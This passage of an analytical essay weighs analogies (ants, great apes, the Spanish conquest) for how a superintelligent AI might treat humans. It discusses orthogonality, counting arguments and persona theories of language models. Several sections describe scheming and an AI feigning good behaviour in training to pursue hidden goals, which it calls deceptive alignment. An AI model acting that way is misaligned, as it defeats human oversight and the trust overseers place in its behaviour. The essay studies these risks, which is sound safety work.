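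This is also the best use of the thesis alongside an analogy about power. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a gorilla comparison much like Russell's, and adds that humans have one advantage, the first move. Together with the orthogonality thesis, this is a reason to take great care over that move, but it doesn't predict how the machine will treat us.

### Counting possible goals

People often use a counting argument to claim that a superintelligent AI's goals would probably, and not just possibly, be incompatible with human survival. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, sets out the reasoning before criticizing it. There is a vast range of goals a superintelligent AI could have, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. So unless there is a good reason to think that training selects strongly for friendly goals, the AI will probably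 have goals outside that fraction.

The essay compares this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
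- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

Each method makes all its options equally likely, yet the methods give different answers. "At random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of a goal drawn "at random" from the space of goals. To know how likely an AI is to be friendly, we need to know about the process that produces it.

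Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a narrower argument that Carlsmith has made about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. The argument is that many different goals could motivate an AI to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so we should expect a schemer, other things equal.

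Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. In their example, researchers trained a neural network to add two four-digit numbers, using only 992 problems out of 100 million possible pairs. Such networks do generalize to new sums, but a counting argument would predict that they fail. The number of ways to get the 992 problems right and do anything on the rest has more than 430 million digits, and in almost all of them the network is hopeless at new sums.

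Networks can represent bad solutions as well as good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope cite, deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of them were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Since ordinary training finds good solutions despite the many bad ones nearby, it can't be picking from the possible solutions at random.

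Several commenters tried to repair the counting argument by giving simpler goals more weight. This version fits the evidence better, because addition is a much simpler rule than "add these 992 pairs correctly and answer the others with nonsense". It could still be worrying, since many simple goals have nothing to do with human welfare. One commenter added that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, because doing so would help it survive training and pursue that goal afterwards. Its good behaviour in training would then reveal little about its goal.

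Another commenter replied that if the conclusion depends on the weights, it is unclear what the counting adds. They pointed to a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would still have fitted everything the agent had seen. The result is encouraging, but the agent was far too simple to deceive anyone, so it is weak evidence about an AI that could.

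Belrose and Pope then put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support that number. It shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours concern for people. They also give a few other reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. These are at least the right sort of reasons, because they concern the training process.

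The 2026 essay grants that counting provides some evidence, but uses legs to make the same point. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among such animals because evolution selected for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for AIs that don't kill us.

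In the same discussion, a commenter who defended counting arguments came surprisingly close to this view. Using numbers invented for illustration, the commenter gave a randomly chosen superintelligent network astronomically small odds of being friendly, but gave one built from a pretrained model about a 20% chance, and about 50% after post-training. On those numbers, a post-trained model is about as likely to diverge by default as not, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what one believes about training.

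### Critics who link values to intelligence

Other writers think the orthogonality thesis is mistaken, or at least irrelevant to real AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that intelligence in the real world cannot work without values, because values determine what deserves attention. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many for any computer to evaluate one by one. Animals deal with this sort of problem through evolved preferences, so an animal spits out a bitter berry without working out the consequences of eating it. Language models deal with it by predicting plausible continuations of human text, and so, on this account, they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that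 a plausible next step.

If this is right, default divergence is false for language models, and the comparison with ants fails however large the capability gap becomes. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, since it covers all possible agents and not only language models. But the first part of the argument is little reassurance by itself. An intelligent agent may well need values to pick out what is relevant, but those values needn't be kind. Humans are the paper's own example of intelligence shaped by values, and humans flood anthills. Any reason to expect better treatment from AI has to come from the second part, the claim that models take on human values from human text.

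A more moderate criticism accepts that goals and intelligence can be separated but holds that separating them makes a system less efficient. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, contrasts two designs. One has a model of the world, goals and a planner as separate parts, so somebody could swap in new goals and keep the rest. The other learns directly which actions earn reward. Developers often prefer the second because it is much more efficient, but its skill is partly specific to what it learned to do, so a policy that is excellent under one reward may be very poor under another.

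Millidge's point counts against the idea that training might give a brilliant mind any goal at all. If he is right, an AI's goals will tend to be close to the tasks that made it competent, and far fewer goals are likely than are possible. Whether that is good news depends on the tasks. An AI that became competent by answering people's questions might come to care about being useful. One that became competent by gathering resources in a competitive game might come to value resources for their own sake, which would make default divergence more likely.

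### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one reading but deny that it supports the argument for AI risk. They reconstruct that argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the argument is invalid because the premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities taken further, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

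They then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would threaten humanity's existence, though they accept that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A chess program can be superhuman at chess and still have no information about the world beyond the board. If it means general intelligence, the AI could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, including on ethical grounds, as people can. For example, a person brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a strange way to live.

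If Müller and Cannon are right that such an AI would revise bad goals, any AI capable enough to escape human control would also be capable of seeing what was wrong with harming people. A wider capability gap might then make us safer, which is the opposite of what the ant and conquest analogies imply.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent reflecting on its goals needs a standard to judge them by. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it wonders, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them. The answer is nearly always the goal it already has. Häggström allows for unusual exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal, and promises to maintain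 a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then agree to change because that would lead to more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, and never to maximize paperclips. This answer is consistent, but it makes it nearly true by definition that final goals are stable. The practical question is then whether real AIs will have such fixed final goals. Häggström himself suggests that people change their aims so readily because they are unclear about what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI might be in the same position, in which case reflection could change what it wants.

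Häggström also leaves open whether moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If it is, and if understanding such truths reliably moves an intelligent agent to act on them, then his reply fails and Müller and Cannon's optimism has a basis. Their own evidence is weaker than that, since they point out only that humans *sometimes* reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, which makes it hard to say that an AI never could. But people who have thought hard about ethics still build dams over anthills, so the human ability to reconsider goals has done little to protect ants so far.

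## What kind of conflict the historical cases contain

The engineer who floods an anthill probably wants ordinary things, such as a salary and cheap electricity for her town. Her goals aren't strange, and the ants drown anyway. A stronger party can disregard a weaker one for at least four reasons, and each is enough to cause harm:

- The stronger party may have alien final goals. Suppose an AI wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an inhabited island in the Philippines. Footprints keep disturbing the count, so it removes the inhabitants.
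- It may be partial to itself or its own group. Two villages share a river, and in a drought the stronger village dams it to water its own fields. The weaker village, which wants the water for exactly the same reasons, goes hungry.
- It may be indifferent, and do harm as a side effect. A factory owner lets waste run into a river because a filter would cost money. He gains nothing when people downstream fall ill, and he would be just as content if nobody lived there.
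- It may have false beliefs about the other party's standing or capacity to suffer. A cook who would never knowingly hurt an animal drops live lobsters into boiling water because she thinks they feel nothing. If she is wrong, she causes great pain in spite of her kind values.

These reasons can overlap. The sand-counting AI is also indifferent to the islanders, and people who profit from harming others have a motive to believe that their victims hardly feel it. But the remedies differ. Learning some biology would stop the cook, and a modest fine might stop the factory owner. The stronger village would have to start caring about its neighbours' children as well as its own. The AI could know everything about the islanders and still see no reason to spare them.

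Only the sand-counting AI has alien values. The table applies these distinctions to the usual historical cases. Each case has several causes, so the last column is a judgement about which was the main one.

| Weaker party | Capability gap | Shared descent | Shared wants | Ability to communicate | Did it shape the stronger party? | Main cause of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Vast | Very distant | Few, mainly food and space | Almost none | No | Indifference |
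| Chimpanzees and gorillas | Very large | Close, but separate species | Some, such as food, territory and safe offspring | Slight | No | Indifference and partiality |
| Aztecs and Incas | Modest at first | Same species | Nearly all | Good, through interpreters | No | Partiality, with false beliefs in support |

### Conquerors who wanted the same things

Both sides in Mexico and Peru wanted land, wealth, status and security. A commenter replying to Kokotajlo points out that in the first years after their victories, the Spaniards left most local power structures in place, worked through local elites and reused the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In the parts of this territory that the Aztecs had themselves conquered, the Spaniards were "simply substituting one empire for another". This is good evidence that the two sides wanted the same things, because conquerors with alien values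 might have had no use for the tribute.

Shared goals also made alliances possible. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés gained allies who resented Aztec rule, and the people of Tlaxcala were already thinking about rebelling when his men took shelter there. The Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards both wanted the Aztecs to lose, and each could help the other defeat them. The Spaniards also fought one another for the same prizes. Pizarro went to war with fellow conquistadors in the middle of conquering Peru, and nobody would attribute that war to alien values.

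The two sides shared some values despite their religious differences. Human sacrifice may have seemed to the Spaniards about as alien as a practice could be, but Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who spent nearly 50 years in the Americas, defended the people who practised it. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, he argued that they were offering the most valuable thing there is, out of religious feeling, not irrationality. Whether or not this justifies sacrifice, a Spanish audience could follow the argument, because Spaniards also valued human life and believed that people owed God their best.

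Bostrom gives a more general reason to treat the two sides as similar. He imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we are used to comparing humans with other humans. If their brains lay side by side, an observer might be unable to tell which was whose. By this reasoning, Cortés and the Aztec emperor also had similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds.

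Even extraterrestrials would probably be less strange than an AI could be. Bostrom expects creatures that evolved to have some familiar motives, such as finding food, avoiding injury and protecting their young. A social species might also have in-group loyalty and resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently assumed, without thinking about it, that the monster would desire women as a human man might.

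Anyone who expects an AI to behave like Cortés may be wrongly assuming that it will share his motives. Cortés wanted gold and rank, and he favoured himself and his own side. Bostrom expects in-group loyalty from evolved social creatures, but not from artificial minds in general. If he is right, an AI might lack the main motive behind the conquests. It might still acquire that motive in some other way, but we can't learn from the history of Mexico whether it will.

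The conquests therefore show that a stronger party can ruin a weaker one without having alien values, since human goals were enough to destroy two empires. This lesson doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, because it would hold even if every intelligent agent had to have roughly human goals. The conquests also can't be evidence that a more capable mind will have strange goals, because nobody involved had any, including the Spaniards, whatever their advantage in weapons or cunning.

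Someone who cites Cortés as a warning about alien values has to claim that AI will resemble the Spaniards enough to act as they did, but also that it will want different things. Each claim may be defensible, but they lead to different warnings. An AI that resembled Cortés would want wealth and power for itself or its allies, and people could understand those goals. An AI with alien goals might take the same land for a purpose that made no sense to anyone. The usual reason to expect this second AI to want land is instrumental convergence, and the fact that some Spaniards wanted to be rich offers little support for that.

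Greater difference between minds can make harm more or less likely. A very different mind may have less fellow feeling for us, but it may also want fewer of the things we need. A defender of the analogy who argues that a very different mind should treat us even worse than the Spaniards treated people so similar to themselves is assuming that harm increases with difference. Yet similar creatures often fight because they need the same things. Chimpanzees in different communities have very similar minds, but conflict between communities has caused about a fifth of recorded chimpanzee deaths at Gombe, the Tanzanian park where Jane Goodall studied them, according to eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era*.

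The reply does show that having the same kinds of values doesn't guarantee safety. This is a reason to worry about human-like AI as well as alien AI, but it doesn't make alien AI any more likely.

### Spanish dissent and its limits

Some Spaniards objected to what their countrymen were doing. Las Casas had once held an encomienda, a grant of indigenous people's unpaid labour to a colonist. Macmillan's *European Debates About Indigenous Peoples* describes him as one of the earliest and most outspoken critics of the brutal treatment of indigenous people. As bishop of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, he refused the last rites to colonists whose cruelty appalled him.

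After years of lobbying by Las Casas, the Spanish king Charles V issued the New Laws of 1542. According to MyHistorian's *New Laws*, they banned new encomiendas and the enslavement of indigenous people, and required existing encomiendas to revert to the Crown when their holders died. The holders in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, the king's representative there. The Crown then withdrew part of the reform but kept the principle that indigenous people were free subjects and not the colonists' property.

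In April 1550 Charles went further and halted conquests in the Americas while a panel of more than a dozen theologians and officials considered whether they were just. The panel met that August in Valladolid. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, spoke for three hours in favour of conquest. He drew on Aristotle to argue that indigenous Americans were "natural slaves" who could not govern themselves, and he wrote that they were almost as inferior to Spaniards as monkeys are to men. Las Casas replied for five days. After a second session in 1551, at least one judge took until 1557 to deliver an opinion. The panel never formally decided the debate, and both men claimed victory.

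False beliefs were probably not the main cause of the harm, though Sepúlveda's speech might suggest they were. If they had been, the remedy would have been information, and a more intelligent conqueror might have behaved better. But according to Salem Press, both Charles and Pope Paul III had already accepted by the time of the debate that indigenous Americans were human. The remaining dispute was over whether they had a right to own land, to control their own labour and to refuse conversion. A colonist who depended on unpaid labour had an obvious interest in the answer. The rebels in Peru took up arms when the king threatened their encomiendas, which looks much more like partiality than like an honest mistake about Aristotle. False beliefs probably made the conduct easier to defend, but correcting the most basic one did not end it.

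History Today reports that both speakers wanted to spread Christianity but disagreed over whether war and subjugation were a just way to do it. So even the best-known defender of the Aztecs and their neighbours had plans for them that they had not asked for. Someone can care about other people's interests, as he or she understands them, and still give those people little say.

The dissent changed the law and language of the empire more than it changed what happened in the colonies. Conquest and cruelty continued after the debate. In 1573 Charles's son, Philip II, issued an ordinance on future discoveries that banned the word "conquest" and recommended "pacification" instead. Still, Charles did stop his armies for a time because he had moral doubts, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of the strong ignoring the weak. Las Casas could appeal to him because both men already believed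 that God would judge how they treated other people. An AI that wanted only to count sand would have no such belief to appeal to. Such appeals can work only when the stronger party has some moral concern that can extend to the weaker one, and even then the people who profit from the harm may be able to block reform.

### Legal protection and decline among the great apes

Chimpanzees and gorillas can't take part in human debates, yet many people care about them and the law reflects this. CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, lists all seven species of great ape in Appendix I, its strictest category. An alliance of more than 100 governments, conservation groups, research institutions, UN agencies and companies works for their survival.

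Most populations are falling anyway. CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023), an official status report, found that the overall position had not improved since 2018. Conservation databases give projected declines of more than 5% a year for eastern and western chimpanzees, which would halve a population in under 14 years. Western chimpanzees had already declined by more than 80% in about 25 years, according to Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017). At Gombe, perhaps the best-known chimpanzee site, eTurboNews gives a count of about 77 in 2024, compared with roughly 150 when Goodall arrived in 1960. Disease is the leading cause of death among the Gombe chimpanzees, so people did not directly cause all of these deaths.

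The protection is often weak in practice. Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* counts only 27 arrests for trade in great apes between 2005 and 2011, a quarter of which never led to a prosecution. Officials confiscated at least 440 orangutans between 1993 and 2016, but courts convicted seven people. Even so, the parties to CITES agreed at a recent summit in Uzbekistan to re-establish a task force against ape trafficking, according to Mongabay's *Chimpanzees and gorillas among most traded African primates, report finds* (2026).

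Some of the harm comes from indifference. CITES counts more than 1,000 mining projects in the western chimpanzee's range, covering 30% of it. The mining companies want the minerals, and the chimpanzees live on the same land. Other harm is better explained by partiality. Poor families in Central Africa clear forest to grow food, and hunters kill apes for meat or to protect crops. A farmer who clears land to feed her children wants much the same thing as a chimpanzee looking for fruit to feed hers. Neither kind of harm requires humans to have goals that are alien to chimpanzees.

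The two kinds of eastern gorilla make a useful comparison because humans have the same capability advantage over both. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Decades of guarded parks, veterinary care and work with local communities brought about this increase. Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Mining, farming and armed conflict threaten them, but their numbers have stayed fairly stable in a few areas that people have managed to protect.

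What happens to gorillas therefore depends on how much people care about them and whether they keep paying for protection, as well as on human power over them. The recovery could quickly reverse if protection stopped, which supports Russell's point that gorillas depend on what humans allow. The recovery gives much less support to the claim that more capable species treat less capable ones as worthless. People plainly value mountain gorillas, but their concern for most apes has been too weak to outweigh other things they want.

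*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 online essay, predicts that a sufficiently capable AI will protect humans because it will see them as its precursors and identify with them, as people somewhat identify with chimpanzees. A commenter objected that people "care about other things a lot more than chimps" and would happily trade away chimpanzees' well-being, numbers and self-determination. The essay's author pointed to Jane Goodall as an intelligent being who did a great deal for chimpanzees. Commenters replied that her intelligence was not the reason, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists, and that most people, including highly intelligent ones, don't care much about chimpanzee rights.

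The commenters have the stronger argument. The population figures are about what one would expect from a stronger party that cares a little and has many other wants. The essay is also wrong to treat chimpanzees as our precursors. In Discover24's *Шимпанзе оказываются в «лесных гетто» из-за действий людей* (2019), a Russian report on a meeting of 40 chimpanzee experts, the primatologist Martin Surbeck explains that humans did not descend from chimpanzees but share an ancestor with them, which lived about seven million years ago. Since chimpanzees did not create us, their fate is poor evidence, in either direction, about how an AI would treat the people who made it.

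The same report cites a remark by the anthropologist Irven DeVore. He said that if space travellers found a creature that shared 98% of our genes, people would spend enormous sums to study it, but such creatures already live on Earth and we are letting them die out. His complaint, which doesn't involve alien values, is that people feel some kinship with chimpanzees and do too little about it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

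Of these cases, our treatment of ants comes closest to complete indifference. People who expect AI to treat humans like ants sometimes answer the suggestion that AI might trade with us by saying that we don't trade with ants, presumably because ants have nothing we want that we couldn't simply take. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes this reason. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, finding leaks and digging tunnels. We can't get most of this work by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs.

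Grace estimates a wage for ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms of food, which would cost around $3 if the ants accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to make the offer more attractive than foraging. She calculates that a colony of meat ants strips about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. A colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States. These figures are guesses, but the ants would still be cheap even if the guesses were quite far off.

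We don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Even simple messages would help both sides. If the engineer could tell the ants to leave the valley by Friday, she could build her dam without drowning them. A homeowner could offer a plate of honey in the garden to any colony that left the kitchen.

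An AI could communicate with us, so this reason for the ants' bad treatment would not apply to us. By Hesse's standard for analogies, this difference is serious because it concerns a cause of the harm. A superintelligent AI might have so many concepts we lack that it would regard us as unable to communicate, but Grace thinks trade needs far fewer concepts than that. A person could understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you", however much else the AI understood.

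Grace's argument has limits, several of which she raises herself. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people can, though perhaps not as soon as it becomes very powerful. So we might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Someone could also object that a creature we can't communicate with is one kind of useless creature, so ants still show how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly accepts this, but answers that anyone who can understand a warning can at least offer to move out of the way. That is true, but it protects people only if they have somewhere else to go and if warning them is easier than harming them.

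Trade also doesn't require the AI to care about us. An AI with alien goals could hire people while they were useful and drop them afterwards. The Spaniards had no trouble communicating with their allies in Mexico, and they signed treaties with them because they needed soldiers. Once they needed fewer, they broke the treaties and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans still kept a favoured status and better treatment than their neighbours, so they gained something from the alliance.

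## Whether learning from human text passes on human values

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns from, and they then choose which of its answers to reward. Neither the Aztecs nor the chimpanzees had this kind of influence over the party that harmed them. According to the training-data reply, this makes language models more likely to share human values than the Spaniards were to share the Aztecs' values or humans were to share the chimpanzees'.

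The difference is relevant by Hesse's standard because it concerns a possible cause of the stronger party's values. If human writing and human choices largely determine a model's values, the engineer's indifference to ants is a poor guide to how the model will treat us.

Barnett also considers what happens after a model has learned from text. He expects AI systems to fill roles that people designed and to share many of our concepts about the social and physical world, and he expects people to constantly inspect the systems and select among them. Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The blogger nostalgebraist, discussing the essay *the void*, writes that people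 have an almost dizzying freedom to choose the details of such characters, but may have made some of the choices thoughtlessly. Even when people choose thoughtlessly, they have more influence over these characters than the Aztecs had over Cortés.

In 2012, before modern language models existed, Bostrom described a related idea, "predictability through inheritance", as one way to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. A digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail might keep that person's motives, even after improvements made it superintelligent. He urged caution even in this case, because the copying or the improvements could easily corrupt the person's values.

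Training an AI on human text ties it less closely to human values than copying a human brain would. A copy of a kind woman's brain would contain whatever made her kind, even if nobody understood how that worked, while her letters contain only what she wrote. Someone could learn from the letters exactly what she would say to a grieving friend without being moved by anyone's grief.

Language models also lack the biology that the groups in these analogies shared, which counts against the reply. Humans and chimpanzees have common ancestors, and both feel hunger, pain and attachment to their young. The Spaniards and the Aztecs were the same species. A language model has no body or ancestors, so anything it has in common with us must come from training. This removes some reasons for conflict, since a model doesn't get hungry, but it also removes one source of sympathy. The lack of shared biology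 is hardly decisive, since sharing it did little to protect the Aztecs. Still, history contains no case of a mind that got its values mainly from text.

### Understanding, behaviour and final goals

A claim that a model has learned human values could mean that it has the human concept of a value such as honesty, that it behaves honestly, or that it has honesty as a final goal. A fraudster can meet the first two conditions without the third. He understands honest bookkeeping in detail because he has to imitate it, and during an audit he may enter every receipt. An honest accountant would go on entering every receipt even if the auditors never came back, because she wants to be honest for its own sake. Only honesty as a final goal would reliably protect people from an AI that no longer had to fear oversight.

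A model could get from text to human final goals by a route with four steps:

| Step | What supports it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text gives a model human concepts | Continuing a story well requires keeping track of what its characters believe and want | A concept can match ours in familiar cases and differ in new ones |
| The model learns human-like characters | Models sometimes talk as if they had bodies and ancestors | The characters include villains |
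| Post-training favours a kind character | Example answers quickly change the opinions a model expresses | Training may reward the appearance of kindness |
| The character's values become the model's final goals | Training tends to reuse what a model has already learned | Something other than the character may control behaviour, or later training may change the character |

### Learning what honesty means

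People on both sides largely accept that models acquire human concepts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why predicting text would require these concepts. They gave a pretrained Claude model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David is torn between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, then writes a lukewarm reference. The model could hardly have written this without some representation of rivalry, friendship and what Linda didn't know.

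Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay that a mind can be given a goal directly only if it already has the concept of that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on more of their genes but did not make people want to pass on as many as possible. Many people use contraception, for example. Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not give humans this goal directly, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. It instead produced motives such as lust and love of children. A language model, by contrast, has to learn the concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in its development, so when developers later reward honest answers, it already has a concept of honesty on which a motive can be based.

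This is a good reason to think that training can do better than evolution did. A shopkeeper can reward her assistant for being honest with customers because he knows what honesty is. But he also knows what flattery is, and how to look honest to a shopkeeper in a hurry. A model trained on human writing learns these concepts too. If the people who rate its answers reward whatever looks honest to them, the concept of looking honest fits the rewards at least as well as the concept of honesty. Learning the concept of honesty early therefore helps only when the training rewards distinguish being honest from looking honest.

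Carlsmith accepts that a model could know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. He claims only that early understanding makes human motives more likely. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but write that "this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. Success becomes astronomically more likely, but the task is still hopeless. Similarly, they say, an AI might end up with drives loosely related to human concepts, but those drives would come from a complex tangle of machinery and would fall far short of kindness as we mean it.

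The monkey comparison shows that odds can improve hugely and still be tiny, but not that they are tiny here, because training isn't random the way a monkey's choices are. The comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question, which is how much training on human text improves the odds of human goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that caring about us in exactly the right way is a narrow target, but that matters only if caring in a slightly wrong way would be disastrous.

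Carlsmith thinks the evidence so far favours his side. Fairly basic training has produced helpful behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training, and he finds this hard to square with the view that AI thinking is extremely alien. He also complains that some people count an AI's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that the problem is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. The complaint is fair, but good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because an AI with bad values may also have a reason to behave well.

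Researchers have also looked inside models and often found patterns that correspond to familiar human concepts. Carlsmith notes that this evidence has a serious selection effect, because people find what they know how to look for. He also thinks that differences between AIs and humans in how they work internally matter less than differences in how they behave. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, but people still use them to recognise cats. Even so, he shares the worry that the motives of AIs built by current methods will remain strange in important ways.

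### Characters learned from human writing

Predicting human text involves modeling characters as well as concepts. To predict a speech by Barack Obama, a language model needs something like a model of Obama, and to predict an online argument it needs to imitate everyone who takes part. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a theory called the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of real and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this theory, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

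If this is right, the Assistant should sometimes behave like the people in the training text even where no developer intended it, and it does. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it also answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. There is also evidence from inside models, where one pattern that distinguishes the Assistant already exists after pretraining alone. At that stage, the pattern seems to represent helpful, professional people.

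A critic in the online discussion of *The persona selection model* objects that such evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whatever the results. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed malice in unrelated conversations, supposedly because malicious people write such code. But careless, well-meaning programmers also write insecure code, so the critic says that if the models had stayed harmless, people would have taken that as support for the theory too. A defender of the theory answered that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful, and that a failure of the bird experiment would have been harder to explain away. The critic conceded the point about the birds. Predictions made before the results are known would be more convincing than either argument.

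Even if the theory is right, human-like characters need not be good ones. The human record includes both Las Casas's defence of the indigenous Americans and Sepúlveda's case for conquering them. A model that learned to imitate Sepúlveda perfectly would have human values in one sense, but those values would give the weaker party no reason to feel safe. The training-data reply therefore also depends on the claim that developers can select the right character and keep it.

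The human text that models learn from includes fiction about AI. When Anthropic researchers began a Claude model's answer with words about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the answer by giving the goal as making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have given it this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such writing matters by pretraining models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI behaves well cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. So a story in which an AI treats people like ants might make such treatment slightly more likely by being in the training text, even if the story is poor evidence of how AI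 will behave.

### The actress who studies drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that imitating a character gives a model the character's inner life. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another page from the book's companion site, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't become drunk herself. If she did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore undo the change.

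Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to kindness. Suppose a company trained an AI only on the kindest things people have ever written. It might speak about a shared future so beautifully that they would cry, but they say it "wouldn't be real", any more than a well-rehearsed speech in a play is real. They acknowledge that newer AIs are trained for more than prediction, but they think anyone who expects the inner actress to become like her part needs a further argument.

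Drunkenness is a convenient example because it damages the skill that the training rewards. A kind actress could predict a bar full of drunks as well as a cruel one could, so there is no obvious reason why training for prediction would remove kindness. There is also no obvious reason why it would supply kindness, and this part of their argument holds up. Pretraining by itself gives a model the ability to portray kind people along with everyone else, so the case for kind final goals has to rest on what happens after pretraining.

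The example also confuses feelings with goals. People feel drunk or angry, but an agent can have a final goal without feeling anything. A chess program aims at checkmate without, as far as anyone knows, enjoying chess. An AI might likewise work steadily for people's welfare without feeling anything for them, and that would be enough to keep people safe.

A human actress also has a life outside the theatre. She had wants of her own before she took the part, and she goes home to them afterwards. It is much less clear that a language model has anything of the kind. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

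- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a tentacled monster in horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.
- On the "operating system" view, the model merely runs the character, much as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own.
- On the "router" view, the model has a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, which can give it a drive that none of them has. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, for instance, the model might switch characters until one of them held the user's attention.

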